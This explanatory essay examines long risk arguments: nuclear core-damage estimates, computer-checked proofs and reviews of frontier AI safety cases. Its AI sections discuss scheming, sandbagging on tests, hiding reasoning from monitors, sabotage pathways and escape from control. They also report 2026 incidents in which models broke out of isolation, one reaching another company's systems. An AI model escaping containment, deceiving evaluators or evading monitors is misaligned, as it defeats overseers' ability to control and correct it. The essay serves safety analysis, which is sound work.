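Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of a rare catastrophe from a very large number of smaller judgments. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches each time a safeguard works or fails. Analysts use fault trees to estimate the probability that each safeguard fails, then add up the frequencies of all the paths that end with damage to the reactor's core. The total is the core-damage frequency, usually given per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year).

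The first large study of this kind, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975, estimated the frequency at about one in 20,000. Manufacturers give much lower figures for newer designs. WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, quotes one in 1.6 million for the French EPR and about one in two million for the American AP1000 in *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*. The group also cites Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, who say that statistical studies have almost always found such calculations far too optimistic.

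By the mid-2010s the world's power reactors had run for a little over 15,000 reactor-years. How badly the calculations did depends on what counts as an accident. The table's last column gives the chance of seeing at least as many accidents as were counted if accidents were independent and their true frequency was one in 20,000 per reactor-year.

| What is counted | Number | Observed frequency | Chance if the 1975 figure were right |
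|---|---|---|---|
| All core damage, on a broad count | 8 | 1 in 1,900 | about 1 in 800,000 |
| Reactors that melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 5 | 1 in 3,000 | 0.1% |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 4% |
| The same, without Chernobyl | 2 | 1 in 7,500 | 17% |

A broad count may include less famous accidents, such as those that melted some fuel at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. Whether they belong depends on how much damage a calculation treats as core damage. The case for counting Fukushima once is that a single tsunami disabled all three reactors, so they were not independent. But somebody who wants to know how many reactors will melt should count all three, and a calculation that missed the tsunami's effect on neighbouring reactors missed a common cause. Defenders of Western designs leave out Chernobyl because it was a Soviet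 type with different physics and no comparable containment building. (They should then leave out the years for which such reactors ran, which would raise the observed frequency slightly.)

The broad count is almost impossible to reconcile with one in 20,000, but the narrowest is reasonably consistent with it. None of the counts directly refutes the figures for the EPR and the AP1000, because nearly all of the 15,000 reactor-years came from older designs, but those figures are also hard to confirm. If there is a 1 percent chance that the EPR analysts overlooked something that makes the true frequency one in 10,000, the overall estimate rises from one in 1.6 million to about one in 620,000. Most of the risk would come from the possible oversight, as with the colliders that Ord and colleagues studied.

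Comparing risk calculations with each other may be more informative than comparing them with so few accidents. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American group critical of the industry's safety record, looked at calculations for reactors with the same design. Risk calculations showed some events as 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at the Callaway plant in Missouri than at its twin, Wolf Creek in Kansas. Analysts first estimated that an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar in Tennessee than at its sister plant, Sequoyah, but after some recalculation the difference was only a factor of two. Real differences in location or operation could explain part of these gaps, but they don't explain the drop from 13 to two, which came from recalculation.

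Analysts also disagree about the same event. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes a review of 19,400 reports of incidents at American plants, in which researchers working for the NRC identified 52 that had brought a reactor significantly closer to core damage. The industry then calculated its own probabilities of core damage, which averaged 11.8 percent of the NRC's for the ten most serious incidents. The two sides agreed on one of the ten, Three Mile Island, where the probability was 100 percent because the core had melted. If 11.8 percent is a simple average of the ten ratios, the industry's figures for the other nine averaged only about 2 percent of the NRC's.

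A large calculation therefore requires many judgments, and analysts who make them differently can reach very different answers. But a smaller calculation would not necessarily be more accurate. Adding a path to an event tree never lowers the calculated frequency, so a calculation that comes out too low may have too few paths, like the shortened fault tree for a car that wouldn't start. The simplest method, dividing accidents by reactor-years, also requires judgment, and its answers in the table differ by a factor of four. Engineers also can't use it to decide which valve to replace. The NRC's staff continue to use the large calculations partly for such decisions. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), writing for the commission after Fukushima, described them as an important tool to support decisions.

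A safety case built carefully from hundreds of reasonable estimates can still be wrong by a factor of ten, so the precision of its top-level claim matters. With an error that large, a conclusion such as "less than one in 1,000" might still be true, but "one in 1.6 million" would not be.

### A proof that exhausted its referees

Mathematicians try to make every step of an argument certain, so their long proofs are a way to study long arguments without factual uncertainty. In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal-sized balls fills more of the available space than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74 percent. In the early 1990s the mathematician Wu-Yi Hsiang published a 100-page proof, but others found errors in it and most mathematicians rejected it.

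Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a much larger proof in 1998. It combined a long written part with three major pieces of computer code. Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009) report in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* that Hales wrote over 50,000 lines of code for it and Ferguson wrote 137,000. A well-known computer proof that four colours are enough for any map used fewer than 3,000 lines.

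The paper had twelve referees, while most journals ask for between one and three. They checked many parts carefully, found no errors and said they were 99 percent certain that the proof was right. But they gave up after several years because, according to Cambridge University Press, they lacked the time or energy to verify everything. The journal published the proof in 2005, although the referees had not fully certified it.

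While Hales was rewriting the proof in more detail, he and his colleagues found that one published argument was incomplete, and they had to add a new section to finish it. Kepler's conjecture was true, but a dozen specialist referees had missed the gap in the argument. Hsiang's proof, which failed beyond repair, was shorter. Two proofs can't establish a trend, but they are a reminder that a reader's inability to finish checking an argument is not evidence that its conclusion is false.

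### Half a million lines that a computer checked

Frustrated by the delay, Hales started a project to have computers check the whole proof. He and his colleagues used proof assistants, programs that accept a step only if it follows by fixed rules from axioms or earlier steps. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) estimates that the project, completed in 2014, took 20 years of human labour. The result is about half a million lines long.

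If each line had a one in 10,000 chance of an unnoticed error, the rate Ord and colleagues used as an illustration, a proof of half a million lines would contain about 50 errors. A proof assistant prevents this by checking every line. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) say in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* that they corrected hundreds of small errors along the way. Readers need to trust only the core of the main proof assistant, a few hundred lines of code that experts have examined closely.

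Computer checking also changed which kind of complexity was worth avoiding. In 2007 the mathematician Christian Marchal found a new way to divide the space around the balls, which made the written part of the proof much shorter and simpler but required more cases and longer calculations. Hales adopted the method because the extra cases, which would have burdened human referees, only added to the computer's running time.

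People still have to check a few things. The team used two proof assistants and translated one statement from the first to the second by hand, a step Hales calls the weakest link in the project. Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means what Kepler meant, since a computer could correctly prove a different theorem. Both checks involve reading definitions and comparing lists, which is far easier than following the whole proof.

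### The Navier–Stokes proofs of 2026

The Kepler project took 20 years of labour, but AI has since made computer-checked proofs much less laborious to produce. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI found a proof that it can. The manuscript has 166 pages, according to The Rundown AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that an AI model then took 17 hours to write a version for the proof assistant Lean and verify it.

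On the same day in September, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released proofs of blow-up for several related equations. Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, noted that they, like OpenAI, had put their arguments into Lean. Both projects allowed an outside force to act on the fluid. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper arguing that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up even without an outside force. Faisal (2026), in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*, reported the next day that they had not yet released a numerical calculation that the argument depends on.

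A check in Lean establishes that a theorem is true without establishing that the proof written for people is sound. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a school-level example. They gave a chatbot a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof claimed that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the original expression is 1 and the claimed factorization gives −1. When they asked the chatbot to turn this proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and produced a valid proof. Somebody who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the original proof was correct.

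Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work. One step in the 166-page paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives (rates of change), but the corresponding step in the computer-checked Lean proof needs five, so the Lean version proves something weaker. Another step has a different bound and a different argument in the two versions. They say the written proof needs the same scrutiny as any other paper because the computer checked a different argument for the same theorem, but they do not say that the written proof is wrong.

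This matters for safety cases because engineers also read them to learn why a system is safe. If a company's AI model wrote both a readable safety case and a formal version, and a computer accepted the formal one, the readable one could still be wrong about why the system is safe. An engineer who relied on the readable version when changing the system might remove the feature that protected it.

### Premises that no proof assistant can check

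The Navier–Stokes result also shows a limit of mechanical checking. The theorem is true of the equations, but real water can't move infinitely fast, so the equations must stop describing it at some point before the speed becomes infinite. Checking in Lean can't reveal where that happens, because it depends on how real water behaves.

A safety case depends on facts of this kind throughout. The coding company could write its argument in Lean, and the proof assistant would confirm that the conclusion follows from the three subclaims and the sideclaim. It would also have rejected the argument without the sideclaim, since the conclusion would not follow. But it would accept the false sideclaim that there are only three ways for the model to add to cyber risk, and the assumption that 60 volunteers with one afternoon each are a fair substitute for real attackers.

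Suppose a much larger conjunctive safety case has 150 steps of reasoning and 50 factual claims, all independent. If a reviewer is 99.9 percent confident in each step and 99 percent confident in each factual claim, the product rule gives 52 percent confidence that the whole argument holds. A perfect mechanical check of all 150 steps would raise this to about 61 percent. Halving the doubt about each factual claim instead, perhaps with better tests, would raise it to 67 percent.

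## Reviews of safety cases for frontier AI models

Safety cases for AI models depend on facts that no proof assistant can check, such as what a model can do and how closely people watch it. Outsiders have examined very few of these cases in detail. The most thorough published review covers a short argument from Google DeepMind about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### DeepMind's argument about scheming

A misaligned model has goals that its developers did not intend, and a scheming model pursues such goals covertly. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe an argument with two branches:

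- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and also basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances that it can act on.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The conclusion follows if both claims are true. DeepMind supported the first claim mainly with published research and an analogy to human employees, and the second with tests on which the model did badly. In some tests the model had to hide what it had done or get forbidden text past an automatic filter. In others it had to notice that a configuration file was blocking its task and change the file.

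The argument is compact, with about 14 claims by the review's numbering. It does not depend on proving that the model has good goals, which would be harder. The reviewers praised it as unusually open about its structure and some of its weaknesses.

### What the reviewers found missing

Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield helped invent, and followed Leveson's proposal to try to show that the system is unsafe. They listed 20 defeaters, 10 of which DeepMind had already acknowledged in its paper.

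Many of their complaints were about things the safety case did not contain:

- a definition of severe harm
- a description of the system, including whether it had tools, long-term memory or safeguards
- an explanation of "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees
- a structured analysis of hazards
- a reason for accepting the doubts that DeepMind had acknowledged but not resolved
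- proof that the model had not deliberately done badly on the tests, which researchers call sandbagging

The reviewers had to define severe harm themselves before they could continue. They defined it as a single incident that caused more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

The reviewers suggested repairs for 12 of the 20 defeaters, none of which involved cutting material. Most would add evidence or reasoning, though DeepMind could address a few by claiming less. This short safety case therefore failed its review largely because it lacked evidence and reasoning.

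The omissions also made the case harder to check. The reviewers spent part of their time building the hazard analysis and system description that the developer would normally have given them. They had noticed many of the problems on first reading. They write that if they had been working closely with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material.

Some of the criticism depends on the standard the reviewers applied. They judged the argument as support for a deployment decision, though they couldn't tell whether Google had used it that way or had published it only as research. Their method also has style rules that discourage either/or arguments. They found failures in the argument but did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

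### Two accidents without any stealth

DeepMind's claim that a model would need exceptional stealth relied on the idea that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers found two counterexamples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

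Nobody at either company was hiding anything, but one bad change got past the normal checks and reached a system where it could do enormous damage. A misaligned model with the same access might need to get only one such change approved.

CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the claim as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both were also accidents. Companies make huge numbers of software changes, so a few disasters show that a harmful change can get through, but not how often somebody who intended harm would succeed. DeepMind could reply that a model would need considerable skill to find the right change and get it approved. It would then have to argue for that directly, since the claim about human employees would no longer be enough.

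The reviewers also described ways a model could cause harm without stealth or situational awareness. For example, an engineer might give a coding agent (a model that writes and changes software by itself) too much access, and a colleague might approve a change without noticing that it made a large outage more likely.

### Eleven tests that were mostly one test

The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported narrow claims about how the model performed on the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the broader claims that the model lacked the stealth and awareness that would matter in real use.

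One reason is that the tests overlapped. Nine of DeepMind's 11 tests of situational awareness were variations on the problem with the configuration file. A model with dangerous awareness might still have an even chance of failing any one test. It would then fail all 11 about once in 2,000 tries if the tests were independent, but once in eight if the nine similar tests always gave the same result. A reader who treated all 11 tests as independent would greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence.

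The tests also examined the model largely by itself. When the model is in use, the surrounding software might supply what it lacked, for instance by putting information about the company's systems into the model's instructions.

The reviewers tried a formal method for weighing the evidence but decided not to publish numbers, because the pieces of evidence overlapped and the estimates would have been highly subjective. The two people who did this found that the exercise helped them think about the evidence, but they did not find its results useful.

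### Lacking either ability, or lacking both

The reviewers' most consequential objection was to the word "both" in DeepMind's first claim. They argued that a model with stealth but no awareness could still do severe harm if someone gave it the information it needed, and that a model with awareness but no stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight. They recommended that DeepMind argue that the model has neither ability.

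Whether the model has to lack both capabilities or only one would change the strength of the argument, even with the same claims, tests and number of pages. Suppose a reader is 90 percent confident that the model lacks the stealth and 80 percent confident that it lacks the awareness, and that the two are independent. If lacking either one is enough to make the model safe, the reader can be 98 percent confident in the conclusion. If the model has to lack both, confidence drops to 72 percent.

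Both parts of the original either/or version could also fail for the same reason. A model that recognised the tests and deliberately did badly (sandbagging) could have fooled DeepMind about both abilities. DeepMind had acknowledged this possibility for each set of tests. If sandbagging accounts for five percentage points of the reader's doubt about each ability, and the other causes of doubt are independent, the chance that the model has both abilities is nearly 6 percent instead of 2 percent.

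### Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a long assessment of Claude Opus 4 together with one review by its own staff and another by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, explain that they avoided the term "safety case" because it might imply that they had shown the risk to be below a level set in advance, when they were only estimating how large it was.

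They concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not completely negligible. By sabotage they meant actions that a misaligned model takes by itself and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. They made three general claims about Opus 4:

- It is unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that require more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks when it takes on complex tasks.
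- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

Bowman and colleagues did not think these claims were sufficient, so they lengthened the argument by also analysing nine ways sabotage could happen. For example, a model might deliberately do poor safety research, tamper with its successors' training data or escape the company's control.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) breaks the argument into 16 major claims. METR agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two, which concerned hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. One of the 16, which METR checked separately, was that low risk in all nine pathways would mean low risk overall. This is the sideclaim that the list of pathways is complete enough. The reviewers of DeepMind's case complained that it lacked sideclaims of this kind.

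METR's main disagreement was about hidden reasoning. Models like Opus 4 often write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic's staff checked this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. METR thought a model might not need to write down a simple thought, such as "this is probably a test". A misaligned model could then act on bad goals without leaving an obvious trace. This doubt affects both the evidence that Opus 4 had no dangerous goals and the case for relying on monitors, because both depend partly on the model's inability to hide such thoughts. METR still considered significant sabotage unlikely, because of its experience with earlier models and because Opus 4 wasn't capable enough.

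Other objections were smaller. Anthropic had cited the model's vulnerability to trick instructions as a sign of its limits, but METR thought this was almost no evidence of how well the model could carry out complex tasks. METR also asked Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, so that readers would know which findings, if wrong, would change the conclusion. Either deleting a few pages of minor evidence or adding a paragraph that ranked the evidence would have helped.

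METR listed 17 minor and six significant issues in a previous version of its review, and nine minor and three significant ones in the final version. Anthropic resolved many of the original issues, and METR raised some new ones.

### Why the two reviews reached different verdicts

DeepMind's and Anthropic's arguments had similar numbers of major claims, but the reviewers reacted to them very differently.

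| | DeepMind on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Anthropic on Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The model could not cause severe harm | The risk of sabotage is very low but not negligible |
| Claims | About 14 | 16 major ones |
| How the argument works | The model lacks at least one of two necessary abilities | Three general claims, then nine pathways one by one |
| What the reviewers could see | The published paper, with brief clarifications | Unpublished evidence, interviews and several drafts |
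| Verdict on the argument | Important gaps, with weak support for the broad claims | Mostly adequate, with three significant issues left |
| Verdict on the risk | None | METR agreed that it was low |

Several things could explain the difference, though the number of claims can't. Anthropic defended a weaker conclusion than DeepMind did. METR could ask for missing evidence and see Anthropic's corrections, while DeepMind's reviewers mostly had to treat anything not in the paper as missing. METR also assessed whether it agreed that the risk was low, and a reviewer can agree with a conclusion despite finding fault with some of the reasons for it. Learning whether the longer argument was better would require the same team to review both with the same access and standard.

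A larger sample might not solve this problem, because companies that publish their arguments and invite criticism are probably not typical. Review by invitation also has limits. METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR says that under earlier arrangements it had to submit some evaluation reports to companies for approval. Companies in the project behind this report could not block publication, but METR says the project was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

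### Later reports and later events

Anthropic wrote a new sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version and then a revised version it received on 3 March. For the later review, METR had five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR reviewed a section of another Anthropic report, about the risk of catastrophe from models that automate research and development.

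These reviews share some of their evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the five passages and the two dozen answers from the earlier review among its evidence. Reusing them saves work, but a wrong answer from Anthropic could have misled METR in both reviews. Counting the reviews as separate confirmations would therefore overstate the support.

Catastrophes are too rare for later events to provide much evidence about whether Anthropic was right about the risk from Opus 4. Events can better test the more specific assumptions, such as that Opus 4 would fail at long tasks in everyday use. METR suspected that very expensive supporting software, such as a program that compared a thousand attempts at each step, might make the model reliable at some tasks lasting an hour.

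An argument that depends on a model's weakness also goes out of date. DeepMind limited its case to immediate successors within four months. Reviewers of the case pointed out that developers are trying to improve several of the abilities DeepMind says are missing, because better planning and situational awareness make a model more useful. They wanted DeepMind to specify which behaviour would show that the case no longer held. This would make the case longer, but without it the case could become false without anyone noticing.

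### OpenAI's dissent report and vetoes

The assumption that isolation alone would contain a model failed at OpenAI in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, the company's models got out of an isolated environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Two employees had warned executives about security months earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives told them the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time.

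In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its actions. As 卜 describes the guidelines, the documents should cover how the company trains the model to behave, isolates it and monitors what it does. Someone other than the authors then looks for flaws in the argument, makes a separate estimate of the risk and presents both in a dissent report, to which the training team has to reply.

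The documents then go to senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head or vice president of research. Any of them can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. The company must be ready to pause every affected run if somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case.

Giving each reviewer a veto makes them more likely to stop bad runs, but also good ones. Suppose that three reviewers each have a 60 percent chance of spotting a fatal flaw and a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a sound safety case, all independently. With vetoes, they would block 94 percent of fatally flawed safety cases and 27 percent of sound ones. A majority vote would block 65 percent of the flawed cases and about 3 percent of the sound ones.

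The reviewers may not be independent, since they all read the same documents and work for the same company. If they all relied on one summary that left out the flaw, three vetoes would give no more protection than one. The dissent report is useful because it gives them a second account of the risk. But it also adds to their reading, and the executives who read it may face the same pressure to release models that led their colleagues to dismiss the employees' warnings.

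### Four layers, but not all at once

In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November 2026, it described how it combines several safeguards. An article in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) lists four layers. They are training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring the model so that people can step in. How much OpenAI relies on each layer depends on the stage:

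| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | Outside isolation, with access to company code and messages | The model's training, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Public release | With customers | The model's training, automatic filters and investigation afterwards |

OpenAI does not yet trust a model's training alone to prevent harm, so safety at the research stage depends mainly on two of the four layers. If each layer had an independent 10 percent chance of failing, counting all four at that stage would make the arrangement seem 100 times safer than it is.

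An incident on 20 September shows how the layers work together. A model in training got past its isolation and found a limited route to the internet. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the job. The claim "monitoring will detect a breach" would have been correct in a safety case, even though the breach lasted for hours. Detection and removal were also separate steps in the earlier claim about taking a model offline in seven days, and each was uncertain.

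OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. It also built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control works even if researchers have not put a stop function in their own programs, and if it breaks down, the models it covers stop too. These features make a common failure less likely.

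The company says it investigates every breach of a safeguard, whether or not it caused harm. These investigations could eventually supply some of the missing evidence about safety cases, because a record of every failed safeguard would show which claims were false.

### When nobody understands the safety case

All of these procedures assume that the people approving a system understand the argument in front of them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that such understanding is becoming less likely. A good safety case used to be evidence that its authors understood the system, because they could hardly have written it otherwise. AI can now produce a coherent document that nobody understands, and companies in a hurry have less time to examine it.

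When people wrote every page of a safety case themselves, 300 well-organised pages at least showed that somebody had spent months thinking about the system. A company can now use AI to generate that many pages in an afternoon. The argument may be just as good, but its length is no longer evidence of the work behind it.

Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers show their understanding in a separate statement. The statement covers the decision, how the company has framed it, the system in its surroundings, and the argument that the system is safe. Decision-makers must be able to explain each of these, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

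For example, the head of the coding company might have to predict what would happen if its filter stopped working for a day. Somebody who had only read the summary could repeat that the company has a filter and account monitoring, but they would have to understand the system to know that both relied on one administrator's password.

The team tried the method on an imaginary company whose robots work alongside people. The company wants an AI coding agent to write software for its products, and the team considered what would happen if the agent were scheming. They started from DeepMind's safety case because the coding agent would be one component of a larger system. But they dropped that case's assumption about human oversight and added a new supporting argument about checking the agent's code.

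They then found three timing problems. There would be a delay between detecting bad behaviour and responding to it. The agent might become more capable while the safety case was still in force. Switching off the agent would not fix faulty code already in robots that customers had bought. The company would have missed all three problems if it had copied DeepMind's argument, which was shorter and already written.

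The team concluded that trying to justify their understanding led them to improve the system and the argument. The result is promising, but the team designed the method they were trying and played the roles of the company's staff. They also devised tests for decision-makers but have not yet given them to anyone, so they don't know whether the tests can distinguish real understanding from a well-prepared answer.

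They also note that when a decision has very serious consequences, the supporting argument may need so much detail that several people have to share the work of understanding it. An executive would then have to know when to trust a specialist. Shortening the argument until one person could follow all of it might leave out details that the decision depends on.

### Can AI safety cases be as rigorous as nuclear ones?

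People who work on AI safety disagree about how rigorous these arguments can become. OpenAI blames the growing complexity of the technology. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 of its launches, puts more of the blame on the company. He thought it rushed from one launch to the next and left too little time for care. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) reports that after leaving, he called for the kind of rigour used at nuclear plants and wrote that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough".

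Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to rethink their safety cases and learn more from established safety-critical industries. DeepMind's reviewers also used those industries as their standard. They note that regulators in aviation, nuclear power and medicine never accept product tests alone and also examine how the company works. But they said the gaps they found were typical of the whole field.

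The gaps in DeepMind's safety case suggest that both explanations are partly right. The company could have defined severe harm, described the system and said which employees would use it. That would have taken time and care but no scientific progress. Proving that a model is not sandbagging is much harder, because tests record what the model does, while the safety case must establish what it can do. The reviewers doubted that behavioural tests alone could ever provide enough assurance for such a serious decision.

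More time between launches would therefore help with some of the gaps but not all. While the harder ones remain, a developer can make a weaker claim, as Anthropic did when it called the risk very low but not negligible. It can also restrict what the model can access, so that the conclusion depends less on what the model is unable to do. This approach requires further claims about the restrictions, and OpenAI's experience in July shows that those claims need evidence too.

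## Multi-step arguments for and against AI catastrophe

People who think AI could end civilisation also argue in steps. Critics suspect that an argument with so many premises is probably wrong, as they do with long safety cases. Others object that dividing a catastrophe into steps makes it look less likely than it is. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) uses a well-known six-premise argument to estimate the danger, and both objections apply to it.

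### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how likely humans were to permanently lose power to AI systems by 2070. He gave each premise in his argument a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| By 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can afford to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power would let them do. | 65% | 65% |
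| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building ones that never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
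| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures. | 95% | 5.1% |

The total is about 5 percent. Carlsmith thought he might add a percentage point or two for catastrophes of this type that did not fit all six premises. In May 2022 he announced that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent. Small changes in the premises' probabilities can produce such an increase, since raising the two 40 percent estimates to 56 percent would double the total.

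He had warned that the numbers were unstable. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood, and when he tried low and high values for every premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent.

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises already accounts for their number, and the result, one in 20, is still high for a disaster on this scale. A better objection than the number of premises is that each may deserve less confidence than it seems to, because people find detailed stories persuasive. Carlsmith shared some of this doubt, writing that the picture seemed like "a very specific way things could go" and that such visions of the future are generally wrong. He also noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it, which could have pushed his estimate up.

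### Donald Trump's six stages

Many of those who think 5 percent is too low rely on an idea from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who illustrated it with an election forecast. In August 2015 the American election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to survive: an early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates and an endgame. Silver gave Trump at most a 50 percent chance at each stage, and six 50 percent chances multiplied together come to about 1.6 percent.

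By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets gave him about a 75 percent chance of the nomination. On Silver's numbers, the chance of passing the last two should have been 25 percent. Yudkowsky called the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy and divided it into three errors:

- People estimate each stage separately, when they should assume that every earlier stage has already succeeded.
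- They are reluctant to give probabilities close to 100 percent, so they can drive any total towards zero by listing enough stages.
- They ignore other routes to the outcome that skip some of the stages.

He did not think the third error had mattered much in Silver's case. The first can matter a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose Trump was either a strong candidate, with a 90 percent chance of passing each stage, or a weak one, with a 40 percent chance. Suppose also that a forecaster in 2015 thought it 20 percent likely that he was strong. Taken separately, each stage then has a 50 percent chance, as Silver supposed. But a strong candidate passes all six stages 53 percent of the time and a weak one almost never does, so Trump's chance of passing all six is about 11 percent, not 1.6 percent. Passing the first four would also be good evidence that he was strong, and would raise his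 chance of passing the last two to 72 percent.

The forecaster in this example has the right number of stages and the right probability for each, but the total is too low by a factor of seven because one hidden fact, the candidate's strength, affects all six stages. A common cause like this makes a conjunction more likely than it looks. The same effect makes layers of protection in a safety case weaker than they look, because they are more likely to fail together.

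Trump's victory doesn't by itself show that 2 percent was wrong, since events with a 2 percent chance happen one time in 50. *Multiple stage fallacy* accepts that Silver might have been right to give Trump a low chance in advance, and places the error in the figures for the last two stages. Silver did think he had made a mistake. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes him admitting that the early forecasts did not come from a statistical model, and Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, discusses his later view that he should have started from 10 to 12 percent. Peter Bruce, in Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?*, says the choice of six stages was arbitrary. At 50 percent per stage, four stages would have given 6 percent, and eight would have given 0.4 percent.

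### When a long chain really is improbable

Yudkowsky advised people never to reason in this way. His worst example was an estimate by Jeff Kaufman, a programmer and blogger, of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had avoided the errors. He had explained in a footnote to his original post that each probability assumed nothing earlier had gone wrong. He said he had left out other ways cryonics could work because he thought only one had a realistic chance. He also said he had wanted cryonics to work and would have signed up if the overall probability had been high enough.

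Kaufman conceded that his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that they alone gave a 75 percent chance of failure, which he later corrected. He also conceded that it is very hard to imagine having seen several unlikely things happen. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post explained why. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3 percent chance that a company would freeze a customer well and keep the body frozen until revival was possible. If that happened, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would also make somebody more likely to invent the technology for revival. Kaufman would have had to adjust nearly every later figure for that possibility.

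If each probability is correct given the earlier steps, multiplying them gives the exact probability of the whole chain, however long it is. Kaufman pointed out that businesses use such chains all the time to predict sales. If 10 percent of visitors to a website put something in the basket and 30 percent of those pay, 3 percent of visitors buy. More stages would not make the estimate misleading, because the shop can count how many customers get through each one. Another commenter recalled that the best participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, had often broken questions into stages.

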